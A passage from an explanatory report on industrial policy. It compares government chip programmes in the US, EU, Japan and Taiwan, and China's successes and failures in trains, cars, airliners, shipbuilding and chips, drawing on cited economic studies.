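Duchâtel and colleagues list several other targets that the government was considering in late 2025, including half of the world's mature-chip capacity and annual chip sales above 2.4 trillion yuan by 2030. The sales target is not demanding, because sales grew by 20 per cent in 2025 to 1.73 trillion yuan and would need to grow by less than 7 per cent a year to reach it. The list also includes breakthroughs in 3- to 5-nanometre manufacturing, which would be far harder to achieve without foreign machines.

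## How have other governments' chip programmes fared?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all entered the chip industry as followers and reached the technical frontier with government help, and China is trying to do the same. Japan is again spending heavily on chips, as are the United States and the European Union. The results so far range from a profitable factory in Arizona to a factory in Germany that Intel planned but never built.

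### The earlier programmes

The American military was the chip industry's first big customer. It bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits made in 1965, according to Goldberg and colleagues, so companies could learn mass production before many ordinary buyers wanted the product. It also required its contractors to share technology.

From the 1950s, Japan's industry ministry, MITI, decided which companies could license foreign chip technology. It guaranteed their payments, which helped companies unknown abroad, and in 40 per cent of cases it forced changes to the contract in their favour. In 1976 it started the VLSI ("very large-scale integration") project to develop chips with more than 100,000 components. The project brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba and spent about 70 billion yen over four years, roughly 40 per cent of it from the government. The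 companies' engineers worked together on shared problems such as printing finer circuits, while each company developed its own products. These rivals would probably not have pooled their research without MITI. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the memory market, though they had also invested heavily on their own.

South Korea made semiconductors a priority in its 1977–81 plan, when its income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. The government protected the home market and set up a research institute, ETRI, which did basic research that private companies considered too risky. Public money paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985, and each bought companies in the United States. Samsung became the world's largest memory maker in the early 1990s.

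Taiwan had no such conglomerates, so the state did more itself. From the mid-1970s its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) ran a pilot chip plant with technology from the American company RCA. The government took all the risk at this stage, then moved the technology into private industry through licences and new companies. One was TSMC, founded in 1987 with about half its capital from the government and more than a quarter from the Dutch company Philips. TSMC made chips only for other companies, so customers could give it their designs without helping a competitor.

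All three countries relied on foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues point out that these countries were American allies in the Cold War, and that American companies shared their knowledge fairly freely. Japanese companies shared much less with South Korean companies because they expected to compete with them.

The United States responded to Japan's success by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chip companies, in 1987. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members roughly matched it. SEMATECH soon concentrated on improving American chipmaking tools, which no single chip company wanted to pay for because its rivals would benefit too. The American industry recovered in the early 1990s, but Intel's success in processors and South Korean competition with Japan's memory makers also helped. Irwin and Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's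 members cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent. This suggests that the consortium reduced duplicate research, which would have given members a good reason to fund it themselves.

Japan's attempt to save its memory industry went badly. NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in 1999 to form Elpida, which later took over Mitsubishi Electric's memory business. After memory prices collapsed, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan invested 30 billion yen in Elpida in 2009, a risk private investors would not take without government backing. The rescue kept Elpida in business for three more years but did not give it enough money to keep up with Samsung. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of about 448 billion yen, and the American company Micron bought it the next year. Micron still makes memory at Elpida's Hiroshima factory, so the production stayed in Japan.

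### The American CHIPS Act

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, although American companies still led in chip design. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to attract factories. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59 per cent of the award money was for the most advanced logic chips. Companies collect the money as they reach agreed milestones, some of which are not due until 2033.

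A tax credit may be worth more than the grants. It originally covered 25 per cent of the cost of a chip factory and its equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in 2025. If all the costs of a $20 billion factory qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion. That is more than TSMC's entire grant of up to $6.6 billion, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*. Only factories that begin construction before 31 December 2026 are eligible, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December.

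The grants arrived slowly. The department announced its first final award in September 2024, two years after the act passed, and Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries delayed projects while they waited. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award in June 2026. Other delays had little to do with the grants. Micron postponed its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030, and the county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. The project also needed an environmental review because it would fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands.

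Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls the act "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". But in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (2025), he also warns that companies will lobby to keep the support after it has served its purpose. Not all the investment since 2022 is due to the act. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, before the act passed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's latest expansion to a trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's customers also need far more AI chips than they did in 2022.

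Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) tried to isolate the CHIPS Act's effect on jobs by comparing American counties with and without semiconductor plants in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*. They found an increase of 110 or 180 jobs per affected county, depending on the method, which implies about 15,000 to 16,000 extra jobs in the chip industry nationally. Verhoogen concludes in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies did not simply take money for things they would have done anyway. The comparison is good evidence that something increased hiring, but the chip shortage of 2021 and the AI boom would also have favoured counties with chip plants, so the act may not have caused all of the increase.

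The act would be very expensive as a jobs programme, with awards of about $2 million for each of those jobs before counting the tax credit. That figure should fall as more factories open, and it leaves out another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related industries. But the act's main purpose was to secure the supply of chips, so the output of its factories is a better test.

### Why TSMC Arizona worked

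In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected. In December 2023 the company and the unions reached an agreement that allowed some foreign specialists and included support for training.

The factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields, the proportion of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city is not a neutral source, but the factory's accounts also look healthy. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reports revenue of more than NT$40 billion and a profit of just under NT$19 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The factory will make more than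 100 million chips for Apple in 2026.

Goldberg and her colleagues found that a chipmaker's learning belongs largely to the company and carries over from one process node to the next. TSMC could therefore bring what it had learned in Taiwan to its Arizona factory, while a new company would have had to start from scratch. Many observers had expected the factory to fail because chipmaking depends so heavily on experience, but Goldberg (2024) argues in *Taiwan, South Korea’s model industrial policy* that they misunderstood who holds that experience.

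At the team's current learning rate of 22 per cent, a new company five doublings of cumulative production behind the leader would have costs about three and a half times as high (1 ÷ 0.78^5 ≈ 3.5) if it learned only from its own production. A factory that inherits all of the leader's knowledge would not have this gap, although it may still pay more for labour and construction.

Goldberg's evidence for this was weaker than her column suggests. When she wrote it, her team's draft paper estimated a much lower learning rate than the current version does. According to NBER, that estimate rose only from 3.4 to 4.7 per cent when the draft included a company's experience on other nodes. The current version finds strong learning both within a node and across nodes. Its data end in 2019, before TSMC announced the Arizona project, so they cannot show whether knowledge would move there.

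However, her explanation fits what happened, even if much of the learning is specific to one node. TSMC had already made 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan, so it was copying a process it knew well. The shortage of equipment installers also fits, because some of the knowledge could be transferred only by bringing in people who had it.

The factory still depends on Taiwan. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging there, so some AI chips made in Arizona have to be sent to Taiwan before they can be used. The company began early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026. TSMC also introduces new nodes in Taiwan first. Its second Arizona factory should begin making 3-nanometre chips in late 2027, about five years after production began in Taiwan. That date is earlier than planned, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said American customers had urged the company to speed up, according to Focus Taiwan's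 *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

### Intel's subsidy becomes a shareholding

Intel received the largest direct award, about $7.9 billion, and about $3 billion more to make chips for the military. Unlike TSMC, it had trouble finding outside customers for its factories. In February 2025 it delayed its new Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, and that July it warned that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more outside customers. It was still building the plant in June 2026.

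In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel in exchange for its support. It would release $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion from the factory award, which it promised to pay quickly. Under the deal, Intel no longer had to meet the milestones in its original factory contract.

The deal gives taxpayers a share of any recovery, much as China's Big Fund profits when its companies succeed. But the government gave up its simplest way to make Intel build. The original contract let it withhold money if a factory was late, but now it has already agreed to pay. The government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of its manufacturing business. This discourages Intel from selling the factories but doesn't bring them customers.

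### Europe's missed target

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. It was meant to mobilise €43 billion, much of it private investment or money that national governments controlled. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the target was out of reach. The European Commission forecast a share of 11.7 per cent in 2030, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022.

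The largest planned project was an Intel plant in Magdeburg, Germany. The German government offered €9.9 billion towards its cost of about €30 billion. Intel, which was losing money and customers, paused the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. TSMC is still building a smaller factory in Dresden with three European partners and up to €5 billion in German aid. It will use mature technology to make chips for Europe's carmakers and industrial companies.

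Hutcheson (2026), in *4 Chips Acts = 2 Successes + 2 Failures*, blames the EU's poor results on its lack of "a clear and executable objective". The 20 per cent target was clear, but the EU couldn't meet it. The target depended on a few large companies, and when Intel withdrew, Europe had no comparable chipmaker to take over the project. Hutcheson describes the EU's second Chips Act as "doubling down".

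### Japan pays TSMC and creates Rapidus

Japan offered up to 476 billion yen for a factory in Kumamoto that TSMC owns with Sony and other Japanese partners. TSMC completed the factory in 2024 and makes mature chips there, mainly for cars and image sensors, and is now building a factory for leading-edge chips next door. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first project made the second easier because TSMC already had local partners and suppliers, and local colleges were training workers.

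Japan's government is trying to turn Rapidus, in the north of the country, into a leading chipmaker. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology licensed from IBM. By June 2026 the government had provided 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) puts the figure at $15 billion, more than twice TSMC's American grant.

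Rapidus has made technical progress. It switched on its first 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and has an EUV machine running. But making a transistor is much easier than making a whole chip reliably. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported trouble with the small memory cells that every advanced processor needs. Rapidus had reportedly missed a summer deadline for getting them to work.

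Another delay came in December. Rapidus still plans to make standard 2-nanometre chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but only in limited volumes. Its chips for AI data centres will not reach full production until fiscal 2028 or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Nikkei. Those chips are the most likely to bring large orders. TSMC was already making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in volume in the summer of 2026.

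Rapidus's other problem is finding customers. In July 2026 it had no firm commitment from a large one (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips, but these are not orders. One executive told Okasaka and Nussey that his company couldn't move everything to Rapidus because TSMC might not take it back if the move failed. Rapidus hopes to win smaller customers that cannot get enough capacity from TSMC. The AI boom makes this more plausible, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia expects plenty of such customers.

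### Hosting the leader or creating a rival

A government that pays TSMC to build locally buys access to knowledge that already exists. It can get working chips within a few years with little technical risk. But TSMC decides which processes to bring and when, and it keeps most of its research in Taiwan. The subsidy also doesn't reduce the world's dependence on TSMC as a company. If TSMC had trouble developing a new node, its customers would have the same problem in Arizona as in Taiwan.

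A new leader would reduce that dependence and give customers a choice. TSMC shows that a government can create one, but it had advantages that Rapidus lacks. It started with technology well behind the frontier, offered a service that no large company specialised in and earned money from simpler chips for years while it improved. Rapidus is starting with one of the hardest products in manufacturing and has to win customers from TSMC. A Japanese official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody will know for ten years whether Rapidus has succeeded.

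Governments tend to announce investment totals and factory openings long before there is much output to measure. TSMC's planned $265 billion investment in Arizona covers 12 facilities, but only one of them was making chips in December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That factory brought in about 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter. TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for chips at 2 nanometres and below once all the announced factories are finished. The second factory's building was complete in 2025, but TSMC did not plan to start moving in equipment until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

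Whether a programme counts as a success can depend on the measure used. In April 2026 Hutcheson rated the Chinese and Japanese programmes as successes and the American and European ones as failures, largely because China and Japan moved quickly and had clearer goals. He said Japan was "well on their way with Rapidus". But Rapidus had yet to sell a chip, while the United States already had a factory selling 4-nanometre chips to Apple and Nvidia.

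## What separates the drives that worked from those that did not?

In 2004 China could not make a train that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. By 2015 it had designed its own 350-kilometre-an-hour model. Over the same years it failed to make a petrol car that could compete with foreign ones, although Beijing had declared cars a pillar industry in the 1980s. In both drives, state-owned manufacturers led at first, and China offered foreign companies access to its market in return for technology. Pairs like this share the same government and banks, so it is easier to see what else differed.

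### One powerful buyer

Chen and Tang argue in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* that the difference was coordination. In 2005 the Ministry of Railways took purchasing away from its regional bureaus and became the country's only buyer of trains. It bought high-speed trains only from joint ventures between foreign and Chinese companies, and it refused to pay if the Chinese partner had not mastered the technology. German, Japanese and French companies competed hard for the orders. In the deal with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million yuan to 250 million and the licence fee from €390 million to €80 million.

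The ministry was just as demanding with Chinese manufacturers. It narrowed the field to three and made them compete on technical standards, but left them a net profit margin of about 15 per cent to spend on research. To compete with CNR Changchun, one of the other two, CSR Sifang had to develop its imported 200-kilometre-an-hour design into a train that could exceed 300.

Nobody had this kind of power over the car industry. Responsibility passed from an industry association to a state-owned company and then to minor departments of larger ministries, which local governments ignored. Beijing wanted to concentrate production in six companies, but cities outside the plan founded their own carmakers, and Wuhu set up Chery in secret. China had about 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They bid against one another for foreign technology, which weakened their bargaining position. In 2001, 60 per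 cent of them made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year, too few to pay for much research.

Chen and Tang also claim that a powerful lead agency is "a necessary condition" for industrial policy to succeed. The solar panel industry is a counterexample. Cities and private companies built it with little direction from Beijing, and Chen and Tang list it among the industries where China has reached the frontier. Electric vehicles are a less clear exception, because Beijing ran the subsidies far more centrally after 2015, according to CSIS. But carmakers such as Geely and Great Wall had entered the industry despite Beijing's barriers. If the government had enforced its plan for six producers, China might have made better petrol cars but had fewer companies ready to switch to electric ones.

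A single buyer works best where the state is the natural customer. A railway ministry can turn down a bad train, but no ministry buys most of a country's cars. The railway ministry also had several foreign sellers to choose from. It would have had little bargaining power if only one company made the technology and that company's government had forbidden the sale. Chen and Tang say their finding applies best to complex, capital-intensive industries with few producers, and solar does not contradict this narrower claim.

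China now tries to coordinate industries without a single buyer. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes how officials match suppliers with customers and companies with research institutes. Companies compete for state support in something like a tournament, and the winners get easier access to several resources at once, such as capital and land. The study does not test whether this works.

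### Established rivals

Boullenois and colleagues found that, in the sectors covered by *Made in China 2025*, Chinese companies gained the most world market share where at least one of three conditions held: the industry needed a lot of capital, the home market was large and often state-supported, or no company yet led the world. State banks can supply capital cheaply, a big home market lets companies grow quickly, and a newcomer to a young industry does not have to match decades of experience. Electric cars met all three conditions, while petrol cars had strong foreign leaders.

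Chips and airliners also need enormous capital and have a huge market in China, so a rule that requires only one of the three conditions would have wrongly predicted success in both. Industrial robots are another problem for the rule. China subsidised robot buyers more than any other country, and by 2023 it had 470 robots for every 10,000 workers, more than twice the 2019 figure. Yet the largest Japanese manufacturers still held about half of the world market, and the largest European ones held almost another third. One of the European manufacturers, KUKA, had been Chinese-owned since its acquisition in 2016.

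The lack of an established leader separates the successes from the failures better than the other two conditions do, but it has exceptions too. China overtook Japan and South Korea, the leaders in shipbuilding, and succeeded in high-speed rail even though foreign companies led that industry. Hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles were also a young technology and qualified for the same types of subsidies as battery-powered cars, but CSIS points out that they failed.

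Established leaders can also lose their advantage slowly. Chinese robot makers reportedly outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, after their market share rose nearly 20 percentage points in two years. Exports of Chinese petrol cars grew fivefold between 2020 and 2024, partly because of overcapacity at home. The "dismal failure" that Chen and Tang described therefore looks less complete than it did around 2015, when their data on cars ended.

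### Complexity and slow feedback

Airliners are China's clearest failure to catch up despite strong coordination. COMAC, a state-owned company founded in 2008, is the only Chinese manufacturer of large passenger jets, and its main customers are state-owned airlines. The government wanted Chinese aircraft to hold 5 per cent of the domestic market for large airliners by 2020 and 10 per cent by 2025. COMAC's C919 made its first commercial flight only in 2023, and when Boullenois and colleagues wrote in 2025, the company had built 16. Air China had ordered 100 but expected only 10 of the 40 aircraft it would add that year to be C919s. A French-American joint venture makes the engines and needs a US licence to supply them.

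CSIS blames COMAC's trouble on the complexity of the product, low production volumes and strict safety rules. A company that sells thousands of cars a month soon learns what breaks and can correct it in the next batch. An aircraft maker delivers few planes and needs a regulator's approval for important changes, and its mistakes can kill people. CSIS also blames the rigidity of state-owned companies, whereas private companies led in electric cars. The comparison cannot show how much of COMAC's trouble comes from the product and how much from the company.

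Complexity alone does not explain which drives failed, because Chinese companies learned to design high-speed trains, which have more than 40,000 parts. They had much more practice than China's aircraft makers, as the train fleet grew from 285 in 2009 to 3,241 in 2020, an average of nearly 270 a year. When a train based on technology from the French company Alstom suffered repeated fractures in its wheel-rail system, engineers at a Chinese university modelled the fault and helped fix it. Foreign companies had also licensed whole trains, while Boeing and Airbus mostly limited their Chinese operations to final assembly and completion work.

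It also helped China's high-speed rail drive that top train speeds hardly rose. One of the designs China imported after 2004 already ran at 350 kilometres an hour, the same speed as the Chinese model of 2015. Chip technology, by contrast, has kept advancing since 2015, when the most advanced process in commercial production was 14 nanometres. SMIC has passed that level and makes 7-nanometre chips, but TSMC now makes 2-nanometre ones.

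### Several rivals or one champion?

China's planners have often wanted a few large companies in each industry. In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Aghion, Cai and colleagues argue that a government should spread its support more widely. Companies prefer to avoid competing with one another by making different products. If subsidies draw several of them into the same market on equal terms, each has to become more productive to escape the competition.

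They tested this on Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007, leaving out foreign-owned and mostly state-owned ones. For each industry, they measured how widely the government had spread its subsidies:

dispersion = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first company's share of the industry's subsidies, s₂ the second company's, and so on. Dispersion is 0 if one company gets everything, 0.67 with three equal recipients, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. The team calculated dispersion for each company without that company's own subsidy, so that its success at winning support would not distort the result.

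Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale was associated with productivity about 4 per cent higher for subsidies, 8 per cent for cheap loans and 10 per cent for tax holidays. Taken literally, the subsidy result means that three equal recipients bring two-thirds of the possible gain, while going from ten recipients to a hundred adds only about a third of a percentage point. This supports the railway ministry's use of three competing manufacturers rather than a single champion, but it gives little support for having 120 carmakers.

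Aghion and colleagues also conclude that support works better in industries that are already competitive, and the OECD's literature review cites them for this, but their main estimates are mixed. Directing subsidies to more competitive industries had no clear effect on productivity. Directing tax holidays to them was associated with lower productivity, as were tariffs on them in most versions of the test. Only the estimate for loans was positive.

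### What went wrong in shipbuilding

China's shipyards had plenty of competition, but the subsidies still brought a poor return. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates that the subsidies totalled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue. An earlier draft put them at 550 billion. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 per cent, but 70 per cent of the extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built.

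The study models how shipyards decide to open, expand, build and close, and simulates the industry until 2050 with different subsidies in place. The return is the extra lifetime profit of Chinese shipyards divided by the cost of the subsidy. A return below 100 per cent means the subsidy costs more than the shipyards gain.

| Subsidy | Examples | Estimated cost, 2006–13 (yuan) | Return if used alone |
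|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land for new yards | 431 billion | 32% |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit | 156 billion | 50% |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster tax write-offs | 37 billion | 74% |
| All three together | | 624 billion | 18% |

Entry subsidies did worst because a yard received them for opening, however inefficiently it built ships. Yards of above-average efficiency received 82 per cent of the production subsidies but only 49 per cent of the entry subsidies. Combining the subsidies was worse than using any one alone because production and investment support then kept weak newcomers in business. In the model, 143 yards opened during the period instead of 64, and slightly fewer closed.

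China also timed its shipbuilding subsidies badly. It handed out 90 per cent of the money during the boom of 2006–08, when yards were already busy and extra ships were expensive to build. The same budget for production and investment would have returned 38 per cent if spent in the boom and 70 per cent if spent in the slump that followed. Hefei timed its support better when it kept funding the memory maker CXMT through slumps.

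From 2013 Beijing limited support to shipyards on an approved list. In the model, subsidising only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned an estimated 71 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for subsidising all of them. But only 31 of the 56 yards that officials chose were among the most profitable, and officials seem to have favoured state-owned ones. A time limit, ideally of three to five years, would also have helped, because fewer weak yards open or stay open when they expect the money to stop.

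Most of these subsidies are unpublished, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from changes in the shipyards' behaviour. If more yards opened than ship prices seemed to justify, the researchers inferred that the state had made it cheaper to open one. Their subsidy estimates may therefore include the effects of simpler licensing or of overconfidence during a boom. The estimated return also leaves out what Chinese exporters gained from lower freight costs.

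Solar had just as many weak entrants as shipbuilding, but they were more useful. Solar companies became more innovative after cities subsidised them, and their know-how spread to neighbouring cities. The shipbuilding study found no sign that yards' costs fell with experience, either their own or the industry's. Most yards made bulk carriers and tankers, which shipbuilders elsewhere had known how to make for decades. Subsidising many new companies is easier to justify when they have something to learn and others can learn from them.

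### South Korea's lasting gains

South Korea subsidised shipbuilding too, along with steel, other metals, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, in a drive from 1973 to 1979. The motive was military, because the United States had signalled that it might withdraw its troops and South Korea had no arms industry. The drive relied mainly on subsidised "policy loans", which made up half of all domestic lending and had interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones.

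Foreign lenders had been sceptical of South Korea's plans, and in 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compares the favoured industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. Output in the favoured industries grew by over 100 per cent more than in the others, and output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. Industries that bought their products also grew, and Lane found no sign that the drive reduced investment elsewhere.

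South Korea's gains lasted after the government cut back the loans in 1979, and some appeared only then. An evaluation that stops after three years, as the main study of *Made in China 2025* does, could miss such slow effects. Lane also finds signs that South Korean factories learned from experience and from one another, which Barwick and colleagues did not find in Chinese shipbuilding. South Korea's drive helped a few large conglomerates to dominate, while China's produced many small shipyards.

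South Korean officials studied what had worked in Japan and borrowed parts of its plan when choosing industries to support, so they may have picked ones that would have grown quickly anyway. Lane partly addresses this by comparing them with the same industries in other countries. His estimates are good evidence that a drive can have a lasting effect on what a country makes, but they do not show whether the gains were worth the cost of the loans.

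### The cases side by side

The table compares eight Chinese drives on the conditions that seem most useful. "Second-best" means a product that works but is clearly worse than the leaders'. The entries are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

| Industry | Product | Foreign equipment or technology for sale? | Market for second-best products? | Frontier | Weak firms allowed to fail? | Result |
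|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Standard | Yes | Yes | Slow | Yes, often late | Dominance, repeated gluts |
| Electric cars and batteries | Fairly standard | Mostly | Yes, with subsidies | Fast, but no settled leader | Yes, often late | World leadership, thin profits |
| High-speed trains | Complex | Yes, from several rivals | Yes, one state buyer | Slow | Hardly tested | Reached the frontier |
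| Ships | Mostly standard | Mostly | Yes | Slow | Late | Largest producer, poor return |
| Petrol cars | Complex | Partly; foreign partners kept key parts | Yes, cheap cars | Slow | Rarely | Long failure, later exports |
| Airliners | Very complex | Parts, but little know-how | Hardly any | Slow | No, one state company | Few aircraft |
| Memory and mature chips | Standard, but hard to make | Mostly, until export controls | Yes | Mixed | Sometimes | Growing market share |
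| Advanced processors | Complex | Not the best tools | Some, mainly at home | Fast | Sometimes | Well behind the leaders |

The two middle conditions, technology for sale and buyers for a second-best product, fit the results best. Every industry in which China took a large share of the world market had both, at least while it was catching up, whereas airliners and advanced processors lacked at least part of one. The other conditions have clear exceptions. The high-speed train drive succeeded even though the trains are complex and none of the three manufacturers had to fail. Petrol car technology advanced slowly, but catching up still took decades.

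Eight cases are too few to prove a rule like this. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example, and several other rules would fit the cases equally well. The condition "foreign governments did not object to the sale of technology" would fit them almost as well as any in the table.

The cases are also the famous ones, and analysts tend to pick industries with striking results. Fewer people write about industries like car antennas, where Chinese suppliers dominate at home but have barely begun to sell abroad. The cases are not independent either. The same state banks financed most of them, often during the same credit boom, and subsidised steel mills supplied the subsidised shipyards. South Korea's drive borrowed from Japan's, so those two successes don't count as separate evidence.

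Hindsight also affects the table's entries. The electric-car market is easy to call open now that the old carmakers have lost it. According to CSIS, early assessments of China's electric-car programme were gloomy because sales were low, the cars were poor and the subsidies were expensive. A table drawn up in 2014 would probably have listed the programme as a failure.

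## What happens when rival governments subsidise the same industry?

The effect of a subsidy also depends on what other governments do. According to *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026), China, the European Union and the United States now aim most of their industrial subsidies at the same few advanced technologies, many with military uses. China built up this support over more than a decade, while the EU turned to these sectors after 2017 and the United States after 2020. A subsidy that would benefit one government acting alone may leave everyone worse off when its rivals do the same.

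### When one subsidy wins and two lose

In the 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a government could gain by subsidising its company in a market with room for only one. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates their argument with Boeing and Airbus. Each could build a 150-seat aircraft to sell in other parts of the world. A company that enters alone earns 100 more than a normal return on its capital, but if both enter, each loses 5. Boeing has a head start, so it enters and Airbus stays out.

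Now suppose Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would make 5 even with Boeing in the market, so it is certain to enter. Boeing would then lose money by entering, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe gains 100 after subtracting the subsidy. This works only if Europe makes the promise before Boeing commits to entering.

If America promises Boeing the same subsidy, both companies enter. Each company makes a profit of 5, including its subsidy, but the subsidy costs its government 10, so each country loses 5. The table shows each country's gain after the cost of any subsidy.

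| | Europe pays nothing | Europe pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| America pays nothing | America 100, Europe 0 | America 0, Europe 100 |
| America pays 10 | America 100, Europe 0 | America −5, Europe −5 |

Once Europe has promised a subsidy, America does better to give up the market than to match Europe's offer. So both governments pay subsidies only if they misjudge each other, perhaps because they commit at the same time, or if they want something besides profit.

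The European gain also depends on estimating Boeing's costs accurately. If those costs are a little lower than officials think, Boeing might earn 5 even with Airbus in the market. Boeing would then enter anyway, and Europe would lose 5 instead of gaining 100. Officials would need to know both companies' costs quite precisely to tell these cases apart.

The example leaves out the airlines, which would pay less for aircraft if two companies competed. Buyers can benefit even when a subsidy mostly takes business from foreign producers. *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by the economist Pinelopi Goldberg, reports that Chinese shipbuilding subsidies lowered the world's freight rates by about 6 per cent.

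### What chipmakers learn from foreign rivals

A subsidy race is less wasteful if production in one country also lowers costs in others. Goldberg and colleagues tested this for chips with wafer-order data that the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group, collects by surveying its members. The survey records the country where each factory is but not its owner, so they treated each country as a single producer. They assumed that a producer's costs on a process node depend on its experience, which they defined as:

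experience = own past output on the node + α × own past output on other nodes + μ × other countries' past output on the node

They estimated α at 0.18 and μ at 0.14, so a producer learns about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from a foreign producer making one. The estimated learning rate is 4.5 per cent if they count only a producer's own output on the same node, 12.4 per cent if they add its output on other nodes, and 22.3 per cent if they also add foreign output.

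The evidence for foreign learning comes from latecomers' starting prices. At the 90-nanometre node, Taiwan and Japan entered first, with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. Latecomers in other countries followed the same pattern at the next group of nodes. After allowing for wages, quality and competition, the team attributes part of the low starting price to knowledge from the leaders. It can't rule out that China subsidised the first years of production on each node, which would look much the same in the data.

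A firm learns little from each foreign wafer, but foreign wafers usually far outnumber its own. Suppose a newcomer has made 1 million wafers on a node and the leader has made 10 million. Leaving other nodes aside, the newcomer's experience is 1 + 0.14 × 10 = 2.4 million wafers, because each of the leader's wafers counts as 0.14 of its own. If it could learn nothing from the leader, its experience would be only 1 million and its costs would be about 37 per cent higher. Without the newcomer's knowledge, the leader's costs would be only half a per cent higher.

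A leading producer has good reason to expand even without a subsidy, because it keeps much of the benefit of what it learns. The team estimates that Taiwanese factories typically gave up 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to sell more and learn faster. But neither the producer nor its government has much reason to count the benefit to foreigners. Governments might therefore spend less on learning than would be best for the world, and rivalry could push them closer to the right amount.

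*International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, 2025) does not observe how the knowledge travels, but suggests that equipment makers, like customers, carry it between factories. It gives the example of TSMC helping ASML adapt its machines to a new node, after which ASML works with China's SMIC. In the 2010s, the rivals Intel, Samsung and TSMC together owned about a quarter of ASML and helped fund its EUV research, and ASML promised that every chipmaker could use the results.

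The size of these effects is still uncertain. Goldberg's slides from October 2025 gave a learning rate of 44 per cent and a μ of 0.05. The paper published four months later halved the first figure and nearly tripled the second. The team also suggests that a subsidy race could become a "race to the top", because several countries might get through the steep early part of the learning curve and then compete with the leader. The team is still simulating such a race and has not published the results.

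### Batteries for other people's cars

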